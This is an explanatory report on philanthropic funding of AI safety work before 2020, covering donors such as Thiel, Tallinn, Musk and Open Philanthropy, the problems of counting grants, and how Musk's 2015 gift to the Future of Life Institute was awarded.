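# Philanthropic funding of AI safety before 2020: donors, amounts and concentration

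## What counts as philanthropic money for AI safety, and when is it counted?

AI safety is work meant to prevent severe or existential harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Before 2020 it was a small field on the edge of computer science and philosophy. Some researchers looked for technical ways to make a capable AI system pursue the goals its designers intended, and to keep it open to correction when it did not. Others studied how governments, companies and researchers should handle such systems, which the field called strategy or policy. Most of the money for both kinds of work came from gifts.

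Two institutions did almost all AI safety work in 2014, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar on the AI Impacts website. They were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that started in 2014, made research grants with money from Elon Musk. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at UC Berkeley in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, opened at Georgetown University in 2019. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that relied on donations.

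Philanthropic money here means gifts from private people and foundations. It excludes government research grants and company budgets, though one research group could draw on several of these sources at once. In 2016 Russell's group at Berkeley had about $340,000 from FLI, $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, and $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a research arm of the US military. The military money does not count as philanthropic because it was not a gift. These figures come from Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and now called Coefficient Giving.

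Donors included individuals, private foundations and regranting funds. Blake Borgeson, an individual donor, gave MIRI $300,000 shortly before Open Philanthropy granted it $500,000 (MIRI, 2016). A private foundation is a legal body that holds a donor's or family's charitable wealth and makes grants from it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, paid most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. A regranting fund collects other people's donations and passes them on to researchers, as FLI did with Musk's money.

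### Commitment, payment and spending

A grant can be dated in at least three ways, so an annual total may measure commitments, payments or spending. A commitment is the full amount of a grant, counted in the year of the award even if the funder pays it over several years. A payment is money the recipient receives in a given year, and spending is money the recipient uses for work that year, mostly on salaries.

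In November 2017, a hypothetical foundation awards a research centre $3 million over three years. It pays $1 million each December from 2017 to 2019. The centre needs most of 2018 to hire people, so it spends only $500,000 that year, then $1 million in each of 2019 and 2020, and the last $500,000 in 2021.

| Year | Commitment | Payment | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $3.0m | $1.0m | $0 |
| 2018 | $0 | $1.0m | $0.5m |
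| 2019 | $0 | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| 2020 | $0 | $0 | $1.0m |
| 2021 | $0 | $0 | $0.5m |
| Total | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |

All three columns total $3 million, but they divide it differently between years. From 2017 to 2018, commitments fall to zero, payments stay level and spending begins. A history that stops at the end of 2019 would include $3 million of commitments and of payments from this grant, but only $1.5 million of spending. In a field that grows quickly through multi-year grants, commitments will usually exceed spending.

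In October 2017 Open Philanthropy made a grant much like the invented one, awarding MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes this as $1.25 million a year, half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018–2020. The whole sum is a 2017 commitment, though it was for a budget that had not yet begun. MIRI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, show how much income and spending can differ within a year. MIRI reported $5.85 million in contributions and $2.12 million in expenses in 2017, then $4.55 million in contributions and $6.05 million in expenses in 2019. Using the 2017 contributions to measure that year's research would overstate it almost threefold.

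New university centres add a further delay between a funder's commitment and the research, because they have to recruit before they can spend. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CHAI was $5,555,550 over five years, an average of about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the centre, if fully funded, could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and eventually roughly $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that after two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

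Commitments are the best evidence of what donors decided and when. Spending is a better measure of how much research was under way, but it is also the hardest to establish, since few recipients publish what they spent from each grant. Farquhar wanted to count money when the work was done, so he had to assume a spending schedule. Writing in AI Impacts, he assumed that researchers with FLI grants spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because money takes months to pass through university offices. He based the schedule on aggregate data and warned that it would be wrong for individual grants.

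### Regranting and double counting

Money that passes through a second organisation can be counted twice. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a regranting fund in 2016. The fund keeps $50,000 for its own costs and gives $950,000 to a university laboratory in 2017. A list of all gifts to AI safety organisations would include both gifts, for a total of $1.95 million, although the donor gave only $1 million. Counting money at only one point in the chain avoids this. Counting at the source gives $1 million in 2016, while counting at the laboratory gives $950,000 in 2017. Either method is defensible if it is used for the whole total.

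There were many such chains in this period. Russell's $340,000 from FLI is both an FLI grant and income for his Berkeley group, and FLI's money came from its own donors. Farquhar faced the same problem with the Strategic AI Research Centre, a project that Musk and Open Philanthropy funded through FLI. He listed it under FHI rather than FLI, and acknowledged in AI Impacts that there was enough regranting that he could have missed some double counting.

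Sometimes the named payee is not the group that does the work. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $100,000 over two years for AI Impacts, the group that published Farquhar's post, to be paid through MIRI. A count by payee would credit that money to MIRI. A $705,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that assists university research groups, is harder to assign. According to Open Philanthropy, it covered one year of support for machine learning researchers whom BERI had hired and two years of support for CHAI. A single entry for this grant does not show how much supported work at BERI and how much supported work at CHAI.

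Donor-advised funds make it hard to tell who gave the money. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor takes a tax deduction on putting money into the account, and can recommend gifts from it years later. The money legally belongs to the sponsor by then, so the sponsor's tax return lists the gift among its other grants, without the name of the person who recommended it. If a foundation funds the account, the same money can also be counted twice, because it appears on the foundation's return as a grant to the sponsor and on the sponsor's return as a grant to the research group.

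Open Philanthropy usually made grants through such an account, a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, according to a statement by the grantmaker preserved in LittleSis' *Open Philanthropy Project and Silicon Valley Community Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship*, part of a public database of ties between organisations. Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of the money, but other donors had also contributed. A later description, Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, lists Good Ventures first among the bodies that award the grants, followed by donor-advised funds and two affiliated nonprofits. Adding up only Good Ventures' tax returns therefore misses some of the couple's giving, and crediting them with every grant that Open Philanthropy recommended overstates it somewhat. The error is probably small for the period as a whole, given how much of the money was theirs,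 but it matters for measures of concentration such as the Herfindahl index (the sum of the squared donor shares), which are only meaningful if each share belongs to an original donor, the person or family whose wealth paid for the grant.

### The public records

Grant databases are the most convenient record. The downloadable version of Open Philanthropy's database, reproduced in DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, has five columns: grant, organisation, focus area, amount and date. This format works for listing commitments, but it has no column for instalments, so a $3 million grant paid over three years looks the same as one paid at once unless the reader opens each grant's page. Two databases may also list the same grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*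 (2017) both record the $3.75 million grant to MIRI, with the same award date, so merging the two lists without removing duplicates would count it as $7.5 million.

The databases are not quite complete either. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says they contain the vast majority of grants, but that staff leave out a few where publicity could endanger a grantee or hamper its work. Some entries combine several similar grants, and most go online a few months after the award, or later if the grantee wants to announce it first. Grants can also grow after the award. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,652,500 over two years for MIRI in February 2019 and added funding that November, so the total can depend on when someone copied the database.

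US tax filings provide a check on payments. A private foundation files Form 990-PF each year, itemising its grants, and must make the form available to the public, according to the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *What is the 990-PF and who needs to fill one out?*. The form separates two of the three dates, approval and payment. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2025), line 3a lists grants paid during the year, and line 3b lists grants approved during the year but still unpaid at the end of it. Unpaid amounts approved in earlier years are not listed again on line 3b.

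For the invented $3 million grant, the foundation would enter $1 million on line 3a and $2 million on line 3b for 2017, which add up to the full commitment. For 2018 and 2019 it would enter $1 million each year on line 3a and nothing on line 3b. Adding up line 3a over the three years gives the correct $3 million of payments. Adding up both lines gives $5 million, because the $2 million approved in 2017 is counted again when it is paid.

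Summary figures can depend on the accounting method. A foundation may keep its books on an accrual basis, which records an obligation when it arises rather than when cash is paid. Form 990-PF has one column that follows the foundation's books and another that is always on a cash basis, so the two can differ. The IRS's *SOI Tax Stats* defines "contributions, gifts, and grants paid" on a cash basis for some of its tables and on either basis for others.

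Public charities such as MIRI and FLI file a different return, Form 990, which gives their income, expenses and assets. It is the best public source for what an independent nonprofit spent in a year, but the law lets a public charity withhold contributors' names from the public copy. The contributions line can also include money not yet received, because a charity on accrual accounting may book a multi-year pledge in full when the donor makes it. Charities with under $50,000 in revenue send only an electronic postcard, which ProPublica does not include in its database. University centres leave a larger gap, because FHI, CHAI and CSET were parts of universities and filed no returns of their own. Their spending is combined with other spending in the accounts of Oxford, Berkeley and Georgetown.

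FLI's returns show why a large gift can be hard to find in the filings. Musk's $10 million gift dates from January 2015, but ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists contributions of only $2.1 million for 2015, $3.3 million for 2016, $2.3 million for 2017 and $2.7 million for 2018. The four years total $10.4 million, including any gifts from other donors. Musk's money may have arrived in instalments, or some of it may have gone to researchers without passing through FLI's accounts.

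Charities' own publications fill some of these gaps. Donor lists can name individuals whom the tax filings leave out, but they are voluntary, often give a lifetime total instead of dated gifts, and usually let donors stay anonymous. Annual reports and fundraising posts can explain what a grant was for and which years it covered. In its announcement, for example, MIRI tied the 2017 grant to its budget for 2018–2020. Because these documents are also meant to attract donations, their figures are most reliable when a filing or a funder's database confirms them.

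### Where the field ends

Even with perfect records, totals would depend on which work is counted. Farquhar included organisations that worked explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For organisations that did this only as part of their work, he estimated the relevant share from their projects. He left out mainstream computer science on subjects such as verification (proving that a program behaves as specified), even where it might help with safety, because its relevance and budgets were too hard to assess.

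Totals depend partly on whether policy work is included. Counting only technical research leaves out CSET and much of FHI. Anyone who includes policy has to decide how much of CSET's funding to count, since the centre studied emerging technology and national security in general, and advanced AI risk was only part of its work. That decision largely determines the 2019 figure, because CSET's founding grant was the largest Open Philanthropy had yet made in its AI programme.

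Companies paid for their own safety teams, so this spending is not philanthropic money, though it belongs in an estimate of all spending on the field. Farquhar very loosely estimated that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the three to four full-time equivalents he attributed to Google DeepMind at the end of 2016 would have cost $0.9–1.2 million a year. By comparison, MIRI had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. Farquhar noted in AI Impacts that, by his figures, a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much but would not necessarily have ten times the effect. OpenAI fits neither category neatly because donors paid for it in its early years, but it built AI systems as well as studying their safety.

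General AI ethics covers fairness, privacy, accountability and the effects of existing systems on jobs and public life. Some donors supported it together with long-term safety, under names that do not separate the two. The narrow scope applies from here on unless a wider one is named. It includes technical and policy work aimed at severe or existential harm, and excludes company payrolls and general ethics. The choice of scope can change the totals substantially. Early in 2017 the MIT Media Lab announced a $27 million centre whose exact plans were still unspecified, and Farquhar left it out of his totals. The $27 million was about four times his estimate of the whole field's spending in 2016, which was about $6.6 million.

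## Who paid for AI safety work before 2015?

The earliest gifts for AI safety went to the Singularity Institute, which was renamed MIRI in January 2013. It depended first on two of its founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, and then on the investor Peter Thiel. From about 2010, it depended on a wider group of technology entrepreneurs and programmers.

### The first years, 2000–2005

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old writer on AI, founded the institute in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", a benevolent system that could redesign itself. Yudkowsky (2001) announced in April that the institute had become a tax-exempt public charity and could accept donations. He described its long-term goal as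 building such an AI, so part of the early money went into plans to make advanced AI as well as plans to make it safe. One project was a programming language called Flare, which the institute cancelled in 2003. The early gifts fit the narrow scope because the institute wanted to prevent a harmful outcome, but a definition limited to research on risks would exclude some of them.

The Atkinses stopped funding the institute in November 2002. Brian Atkins told its followers that personal financial problems had forced the couple to stop giving, but that both would stay on the board and still thought the institute worth helping. He said the donations in its main fund were unaffected. Yudkowsky (2002) passed on this message in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, a title that suggests the couple had been paying for his own research post.

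The tax returns are consistent with that. They show that the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005, and that none of this money came from public donations, because he was an officer of the charity. These details come from *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the 2002–2009 returns by a writer who had no connection with the institute and had never donated to it. The size of the Atkinses' support is unclear. They are not on MIRI's later lists of donors who gave $5,000 or more, but those lists include only people who wanted public acknowledgement.

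The sums in these years were small. According to *SIAI*, the institute had about $32,000 left at the end of 2004. A year later it had about $95,000, after correcting for roughly $70,000 of costs that seem to be missing from the 2005 accounts. ProPublica has copies of the institute's tax returns back to 2001 but gives revenue figures only from 2010.

### Peter Thiel's gifts

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a venture capitalist, first appears as a donor in a matching drive that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. He promised to match other donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000. The drive reached that limit, so it raised $200,000, half of it from him. He joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006.

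Donations then rose and stayed higher, mainly because of a few large donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr. $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These three gifts totaled $323,000 and made up most of that year's donations, according to *SIAI*. Thiel, the largest donor of the three, gave only 39% of the $323,000.

*Thiel Foundation*, a profile on the longevity enthusiasts' website Live Forever Club, credits Thiel with $200,000 of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. He may have paid part of that later, or other donors may not have given enough to use up the match. The $125,000 is the better figure for 2007 because it comes from the institute's tax return.

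The Thiel Foundation, Peter Thiel's private foundation, has given MIRI $1,627,000 in all, according to both the November 2021 and April 2026 editions of MIRI's *Top Contributors*. The 2021 edition lists the foundation among past donors, not among "recent" donors, who gave at least $500 in 2015 or later, so practically all of its money arrived before 2015.

Most of these donations have no public date. If the $1,627,000 includes the $100,000 match and the 2007 gift, the undated donations come to about $1.4 million, most of it probably given between 2008 and 2014. Thiel also put $500,000 into MetaMed, a medical research company that the institute's president, Michael Vassar, left to co-found in 2012. That money does not belong in the total because MetaMed did not work on AI safety.

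### Donations and conference income

Thiel also worked with the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of technology first held at Stanford in 2006. The institute's total revenue therefore includes ticket sales and sponsorship as well as gifts. The institute's director advertised tickets at $50 for the 2007 event in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007), and the tax returns first show conference income that year, although *SIAI* dates the first admission charges to 2008. The 2007 event cost about $102,000.

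ProPublica separates donations from programme income, the money a charity earns from its activities. The institute's programme income came from the Summit until December 2012, when Singularity University, an education company in California, agreed to buy the conference. The figures below are in thousands of dollars. Total revenue also includes small amounts of investment and other income.

| Year | Donations | Programme income | Gain or loss on asset sales | Total revenue | Expenses |
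|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 756 | 159 | 0 | 915 | 645 |
| 2011 | 664 | 282 | 0 | 946 | 956 |
| 2012 | 1,006 | 295 | 332 | 1,634 | 1,314 |
| 2013 | 1,329 | 1 | 366 | 1,722 | 702 |
| 2014 | 1,238 | 7 | −129 | 1,128 | 948 |

Total revenue did not closely track donations in these years. It rose by 3% in 2011, although donations fell by 12%. In 2014 it fell by 35%, mostly because a gain on asset sales turned into a loss, while donations fell by 7%. The sale of the Summit may explain part of the gains in 2012 or 2013, but ProPublica does not identify the assets sold. Over the five years the institute received $4.99 million in donations, 79% of its revenue.

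Expenses need a similar correction, because before 2013 they included the cost of running the Summit conference. In February 2011 the institute's staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the Summit slightly more than paid for itself. If it roughly broke even from 2010 to 2012, its costs about equalled its programme income, and subtracting that income from expenses leaves about $490,000 of other spending in 2010, $670,000 in 2011 and $1.02 million in 2012.

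The estimate for 2010 fits what the staff said about their costs. Four full-time employees earned a total of $226,000 a year, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky. Another $15,000 a month went on a programme of visiting fellows, most of whom received room, board and in some cases a monthly allowance. Together these come to about $406,000 a year, which leaves about $80,000 of the estimate for everything else.

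Even the corrected figures include more than AI safety research. The institute also ran LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and developed the training programme that became the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012. Donors may have valued this work as a way to find future researchers, but it was not AI research. Expenses fell by almost half in 2013, after the institute sold the Summit and established the training programme under its own name. Spending on non-executive salaries rose from $80,000 in 2013 to $254,000 in 2014, so the 2014 budget is a better measure of AI safety work than the larger 2012 budget.

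In November 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803 in donations, almost as much as Thiel gave in 2007. It later recovered part of the money through legal action. When it discovered the theft, its reserves would not have covered a year of spending, so losing a single large donor would probably have forced it to cut back.

### Tallinn and the wider group of donors

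Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, was supporting the institute by the end of 2010. He and Edwin Evans, a technology entrepreneur, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations made between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists no earlier gift from Tallinn. It does not divide the $125,000 between the two men, so we know only that Tallinn gave at most that amount through the drive. In May and June 2011, Tallinn discussed the institute's work at length with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell.

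By November 2021 Tallinn had given MIRI $1,085,447, but that total includes gifts from 2015 onwards. The same is true of MIRI's totals for several other early supporters, including Evans ($564,197) and Loren Merritt, a programmer who worked on video compression software ($750,000). Because both gave at least $500 after 2014, MIRI listed them among its recent donors and published only a lifetime total for each. Their gifts before 2015 could make up nearly all of those totals or only a small part.

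Large donors also held positions in the organisation. In 2011 a commenter on *SIAI* who knew the institute's affairs wrote that its board consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. Evans was the board's unpaid chair in 2014.

Small donors far outnumbered large ones, but their share of the money is hard to establish. MIRI had counted 4,473 contributors over its history by November 2021 and named about 170 who had given at least $5,000. Of those, 38 are in the "past" group, who gave almost entirely before 2015. They gave about $2.45 million in total, two-thirds of it from the Thiel Foundation. That total excludes Tallinn, Evans, Merritt and everyone else who kept giving, as well as Zahra, who gave $123,000 in 2007 but is not on the list.

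This sum is not directly comparable to the $4.99 million that the institute received from 2010 to 2014, because some of it arrived before 2010. MIRI's totals for recent donors also include "matching funds leveraged", meaning extra money that a donor's gift attracted. If a supporter gave $3,000 and another donor matched it, the supporter could appear on the list with $6,000 and pass the $5,000 threshold. The matching $3,000 might also be counted under the donor who gave it.

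The institute's matching drives combined the two kinds of support. Thiel paid for half of the 2005–06 drive by matching other people's gifts up to $100,000, though some of those gifts may also have come from large donors. Small gifts alone could raise very little. In 2011 the institute's Facebook fundraising page, one of several channels, had collected only $9,606, equal to little more than 1% of the donations received in 2010.

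Thiel's importance had probably declined by then. Even if all of his foundation's $1,627,000 had arrived between 2010 and 2014, it would have been about a third of the donations the institute received in those years. The true share was almost certainly lower, since he had been giving since 2006. The institute's own activities brought in some of the new supporters. Yudkowsky began publishing his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online in 2010, and at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first heard of the institute through the story.

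### Oxford, Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute

FHI was funded differently because it was part of a university. It opened in 2005 within Oxford's James Martin 21st Century School, which was founded with a gift from the technology writer James Martin. The school studied many problems of the coming century, so only the part of Martin's gift that reached FHI and paid for work on AI belongs in a total for AI safety.

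Tallinn was also a prominent donor to FHI, and Musk was another of its funders, according to *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020). The article gives no dates or amounts for either man's gifts, so they could have come before or after 2015. Musk's known contribution to AI strategy work at Oxford, through FLI, began after that date.

How much of FHI's work concerned AI is partly a matter of judgement. Farquhar estimated $0.80 million for 2014 and classed all of it as AI strategy, but he described the programme as "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. AI was central to that subject, which also covered other technologies and risks. Counting only projects specifically about AI would give a lower figure. The estimate is also less certain than MIRI's published accounts because it came from a conversation.

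Tallinn helped to found two more organisations before 2015. In 2012 he started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. It studies dangers that could end civilisation or cause human extinction, including AI. In 2014 he co-founded FLI. Kahn confirms that Tallinn co-founded both but does not say how much he contributed to starting them, so we cannot add a sum for either to his giving for these years.

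Farquhar's 2014 total includes no AI safety spending for FLI and leaves out the Cambridge centre. Any founding money spent on AI would raise the total, but adding the centre's whole budget would overstate it, because the centre's subject is broader than AI.

### The field in 2014

Farquhar's total for 2014 was $1.75 million, made up of $0.95 million for MIRI and $0.80 million for FHI. The MIRI figure matches the $947,787 of expenses on MIRI's tax return, so it includes administration and fundraising as well as research.

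MIRI paid for its 2014 budget almost entirely with donations, since it no longer had the Summit and its programme income was only $6,794. The Thiel Foundation, Tallinn, Evans, Cartmell and many smaller donors had all supported it by then, but their lifetime totals do not show who funded that year's budget, and MIRI does not have to name its donors in its public tax return. Martin and Tallinn are known to have supported FHI, but neither the school's origins nor Tallinn's reputation as a donor shows how much of the $0.80 million came from them.

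In 2014, MIRI received $1.24 million in donations, about $290,000 more than it spent. It ended the year with net assets of $2.19 million, enough for more than two years at that year's rate of spending. Four years earlier, it had held $440,000, enough for about eight months at its rate of spending then.

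## What did Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute pay for?

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, almost six times what the whole field had spent in 2014. The money paid for most of the 37 awards FLI announced that July and all ten it announced in 2018. The two award lists account for about $7.5 million of the gift. The gift was separate from Musk's donations to OpenAI.

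### From the conference to the call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began 2015 with a three-day conference in Puerto Rico, where 79 participants discussed how to keep advanced AI beneficial. Tallinn was the event's only funder, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report*. FLI reported spending 5% of $2.9 million, or about $145,000, on conferences that year, mainly on this one, so Tallinn's gift for it was probably no larger than that.

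The meeting led to an open letter on AI research, which more than 8,600 people signed, and to a list of research priorities that FLI later used as the basis for its grants. Musk took part, and his gift became public on 15 January. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted him as "today committing $10M". On the same day CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, wrote that Musk had already provided the money and that most of it would go to technical AI research. Musk's word "committing" is the safer description, because FLI did not receive $10 million that year.

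FLI then invited researchers at universities and other nonprofits to apply for about $6 million, the first part of the gift. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered two kinds of grant. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would support a small team for up to three years. Centre grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million would establish a research centre on AI policy and forecasting.

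Applicants had until 1 March to submit a short proposal with a project summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. A panel chosen by FLI screened these and invited the best applicants to submit a full proposal by 17 May, with a detailed budget and, for projects, up to 15 pages describing the research. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially. A panel of scientists then ranked them and could adjust their budgets before FLI announced the results on 1 July.

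Reviewers had to judge each proposal by its expected benefit per dollar. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then, including research on near-term problems that could be a first step. It also wanted projects that ordinary science funders would probably reject as too speculative or long-term. About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, more than 17 times the money on offer.

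### Open Philanthropy's contribution

FLI had to pay out the $6 million evenly, $2 million in each of three years, but applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support. This made the money hard to use in full. If the panel had awarded all of the first year's $2 million and a quarter of it had gone to one-year projects, the continuing projects would have used only $1.5 million in each of the second and third years, leaving $500,000 a year unused.

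Open Philanthropy followed the competition from the start so that it could add money if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and also sat on FLI's review panel. They concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the final panel meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group. Good Ventures dates the award to August 2015, a month after FLI announced the winners.

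The extra money could pay for shorter projects without leaving gaps in later years. Lempel also helped rework about ten budgets to fit the three-year schedule of Musk's money. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded the additional projects without its grant, though it expected some could have found support elsewhere.

FLI and Open Philanthropy did not always have the same interests. FLI was both asking Open Philanthropy for money and supplying the information Open Philanthropy needed to decide how much to give. After the first round, FLI gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many proposals were high-quality, based on a poll of its reviewers. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied, but it still judged the overall quality high and was pleased with the panel's decisions.

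### The 37 awards

The 2015 awards were 32 project grants, one centre grant and four grants for conferences and education. Of these 37 awards, 29 went to people at universities, according to the affiliations in FLI's list. The largest was $1.5 million, the maximum FLI had offered, to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for the Strategic AI Research Centre. The next largest was $342,727 to Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and the smallest was $20,000 to Kaj Sotala for work on teaching human values to AI systems. The median award was $125,000. The average was higher, at $181,000, because the Oxford centre received 22% of the money.

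The table compares the awards with the rough split that FLI had expected when it invited applications. The classification relies on the projects' titles and summaries.

| Type of work | Expected share | Awards | Amount | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and other technical research | 50% | 25 | $4.03m | 60% |
| AI policy centre | 20% | 1 | $1.50m | 22% |
| Law, ethics, economics and strategy | 15% | 7 | $0.72m | 11% |
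| Conferences and education | 15% | 4 | $0.45m | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 37 | $6.70m | 100% |

Technical research received more than FLI had expected, and education received less than half its expected share. A few projects could go in either of two rows. Moving Michael Wellman's $200,000 project on AI threats to the financial system out of the technical row would lower the technical share to 57%. The Oxford centre also planned some technical research, so dividing its budget between rows would raise the technical share.

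Several technical teams worked on how an AI system could learn what people want. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to improve algorithms that infer people's preferences from their choices. Such algorithms usually assume that people make the best possible choices, so they could infer from someone's procrastination that the person preferred not to finish the work. Evans wanted to build ordinary human errors and impulses into the model so that the algorithm would not mistake them for preferences. Paul Christiano at Berkeley received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human overseer would have told them to do, without asking the overseer about every decision. His approach would fail if the system predicted the overseer wrongly, a problem he also proposed to study.

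Other grantees worked on reliability. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University received $200,000 for methods that let a system detect situations unlike anything in its model of the world, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Benja Fallenstein at MIRI received $250,000, partly to improve simple mathematical models of a "corrigible" agent, one that does not resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals.

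The strategy grants were smaller. Seth Baum received $100,000 to map the steps by which people might build an AI system far more capable than themselves. He planned to use fault trees, diagrams engineers use to trace how separate failures combine into an accident, and to estimate which interventions would reduce the risk most. AI Impacts received $49,310, through MIRI, to study when human-level AI might arrive and whether progress towards it might come in sudden jumps.

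The Oxford centre was a joint project with CSER. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put the grant at £1 million and described a planned team of computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts. Spread over three years, the $1.5 million grant would be $500,000 a year. Farquhar had estimated FHI's spending on AI in 2014 at $800,000, so the grant was a large addition even if Cambridge received part of it. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* reported that the institute grew by a third that year, although it also worked on biotechnology and other subjects.

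The share of the money that went to people already in the field depends on who is counted as being in it in 2015. If the field is limited to MIRI and FHI, which had done almost all the work in 2014, the awards to Bostrom, Fallenstein and AI Impacts come to $1.80 million, or 27% of the total. Adding Evans, Christiano, Sotala, Baum and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford raises this to $2.32 million, or 35%. Most of that was Bostrom's grant for the Oxford research centre. Without that grant, the wider group received only 16% of the remaining money, so the project grants mainly supported people outside the small circle that earlier donors had funded.

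Some of the awards fall outside AI safety in the narrow sense. Michael Webb's study of AI and the economy and Moshe Vardi's conference on the future of work, which together received $145,318, were about jobs. Peter Asaro's project on legal liability for autonomous systems and Heather Roff's on autonomous weapons, which together received $253,892, are harder to classify because both dealt with controlling increasingly independent machines. Excluding all four would lower the 2015 total by about $400,000, or 6%.

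### Which total is right?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published several totals for the 2015 round. In July 2015 it planned to award "about $7 million", according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The $11 million in that title covers the whole programme, including Musk's $10 million and Open Philanthropy's grant. FLI's 2015 annual report gives both $7.1 million and $7 million. A later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients.

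The awards add up to $6,704,830, which matches none of these figures. That total consists of $4,756,023 for the project grants in the annual report, $1,500,000 for the centre grant, and $448,807 for the conference and education grants.

FLI was probably describing its budget when it gave the higher figures. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 made $7,186,000 available, close to the $7.1 million in the annual report. The rule about even yearly payments could have kept FLI from awarding all of it. The $6.5 million may be what FLI finally paid, since later instalments of the multi-year awards depended on progress, but FLI does not explain the figure. For commitments in 2015, $6.70 million is the best total because it can be checked award by award.

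If all of Open Philanthropy's money went into these awards, it paid for 18% of them and Musk paid for the other 82%, or $5,518,830. No record shows which donor paid for which projects. If the awards totalled $6.5 million instead, Musk's share would be about $5.3 million. Under the limit for the round, his share could not have been more than $6 million. Open Philanthropy also made a *Future of Life Institute General Support* grant for FLI's activities in 2016, which is not part of this programme's total.

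### Results and doubts

About a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimated that about eight of the 37 funded projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant. The size of the grant supports this estimate, since eight project grants of average size would have cost $1.19 million, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave. Some of the eight might still have gone ahead without its money if FLI had cut other budgets. From their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy judged that six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

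Amodei's place on the review panel may have affected the choice of projects as much as the money did. He argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy believed would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten advanced, and four of those eventually received grants.

The small budgets surprised Open Philanthropy. Many projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than the funder would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Spreading all 37 listed awards over three years gives the same average, but leaving out the Oxford centre's award lowers it to about $48,000 a year.

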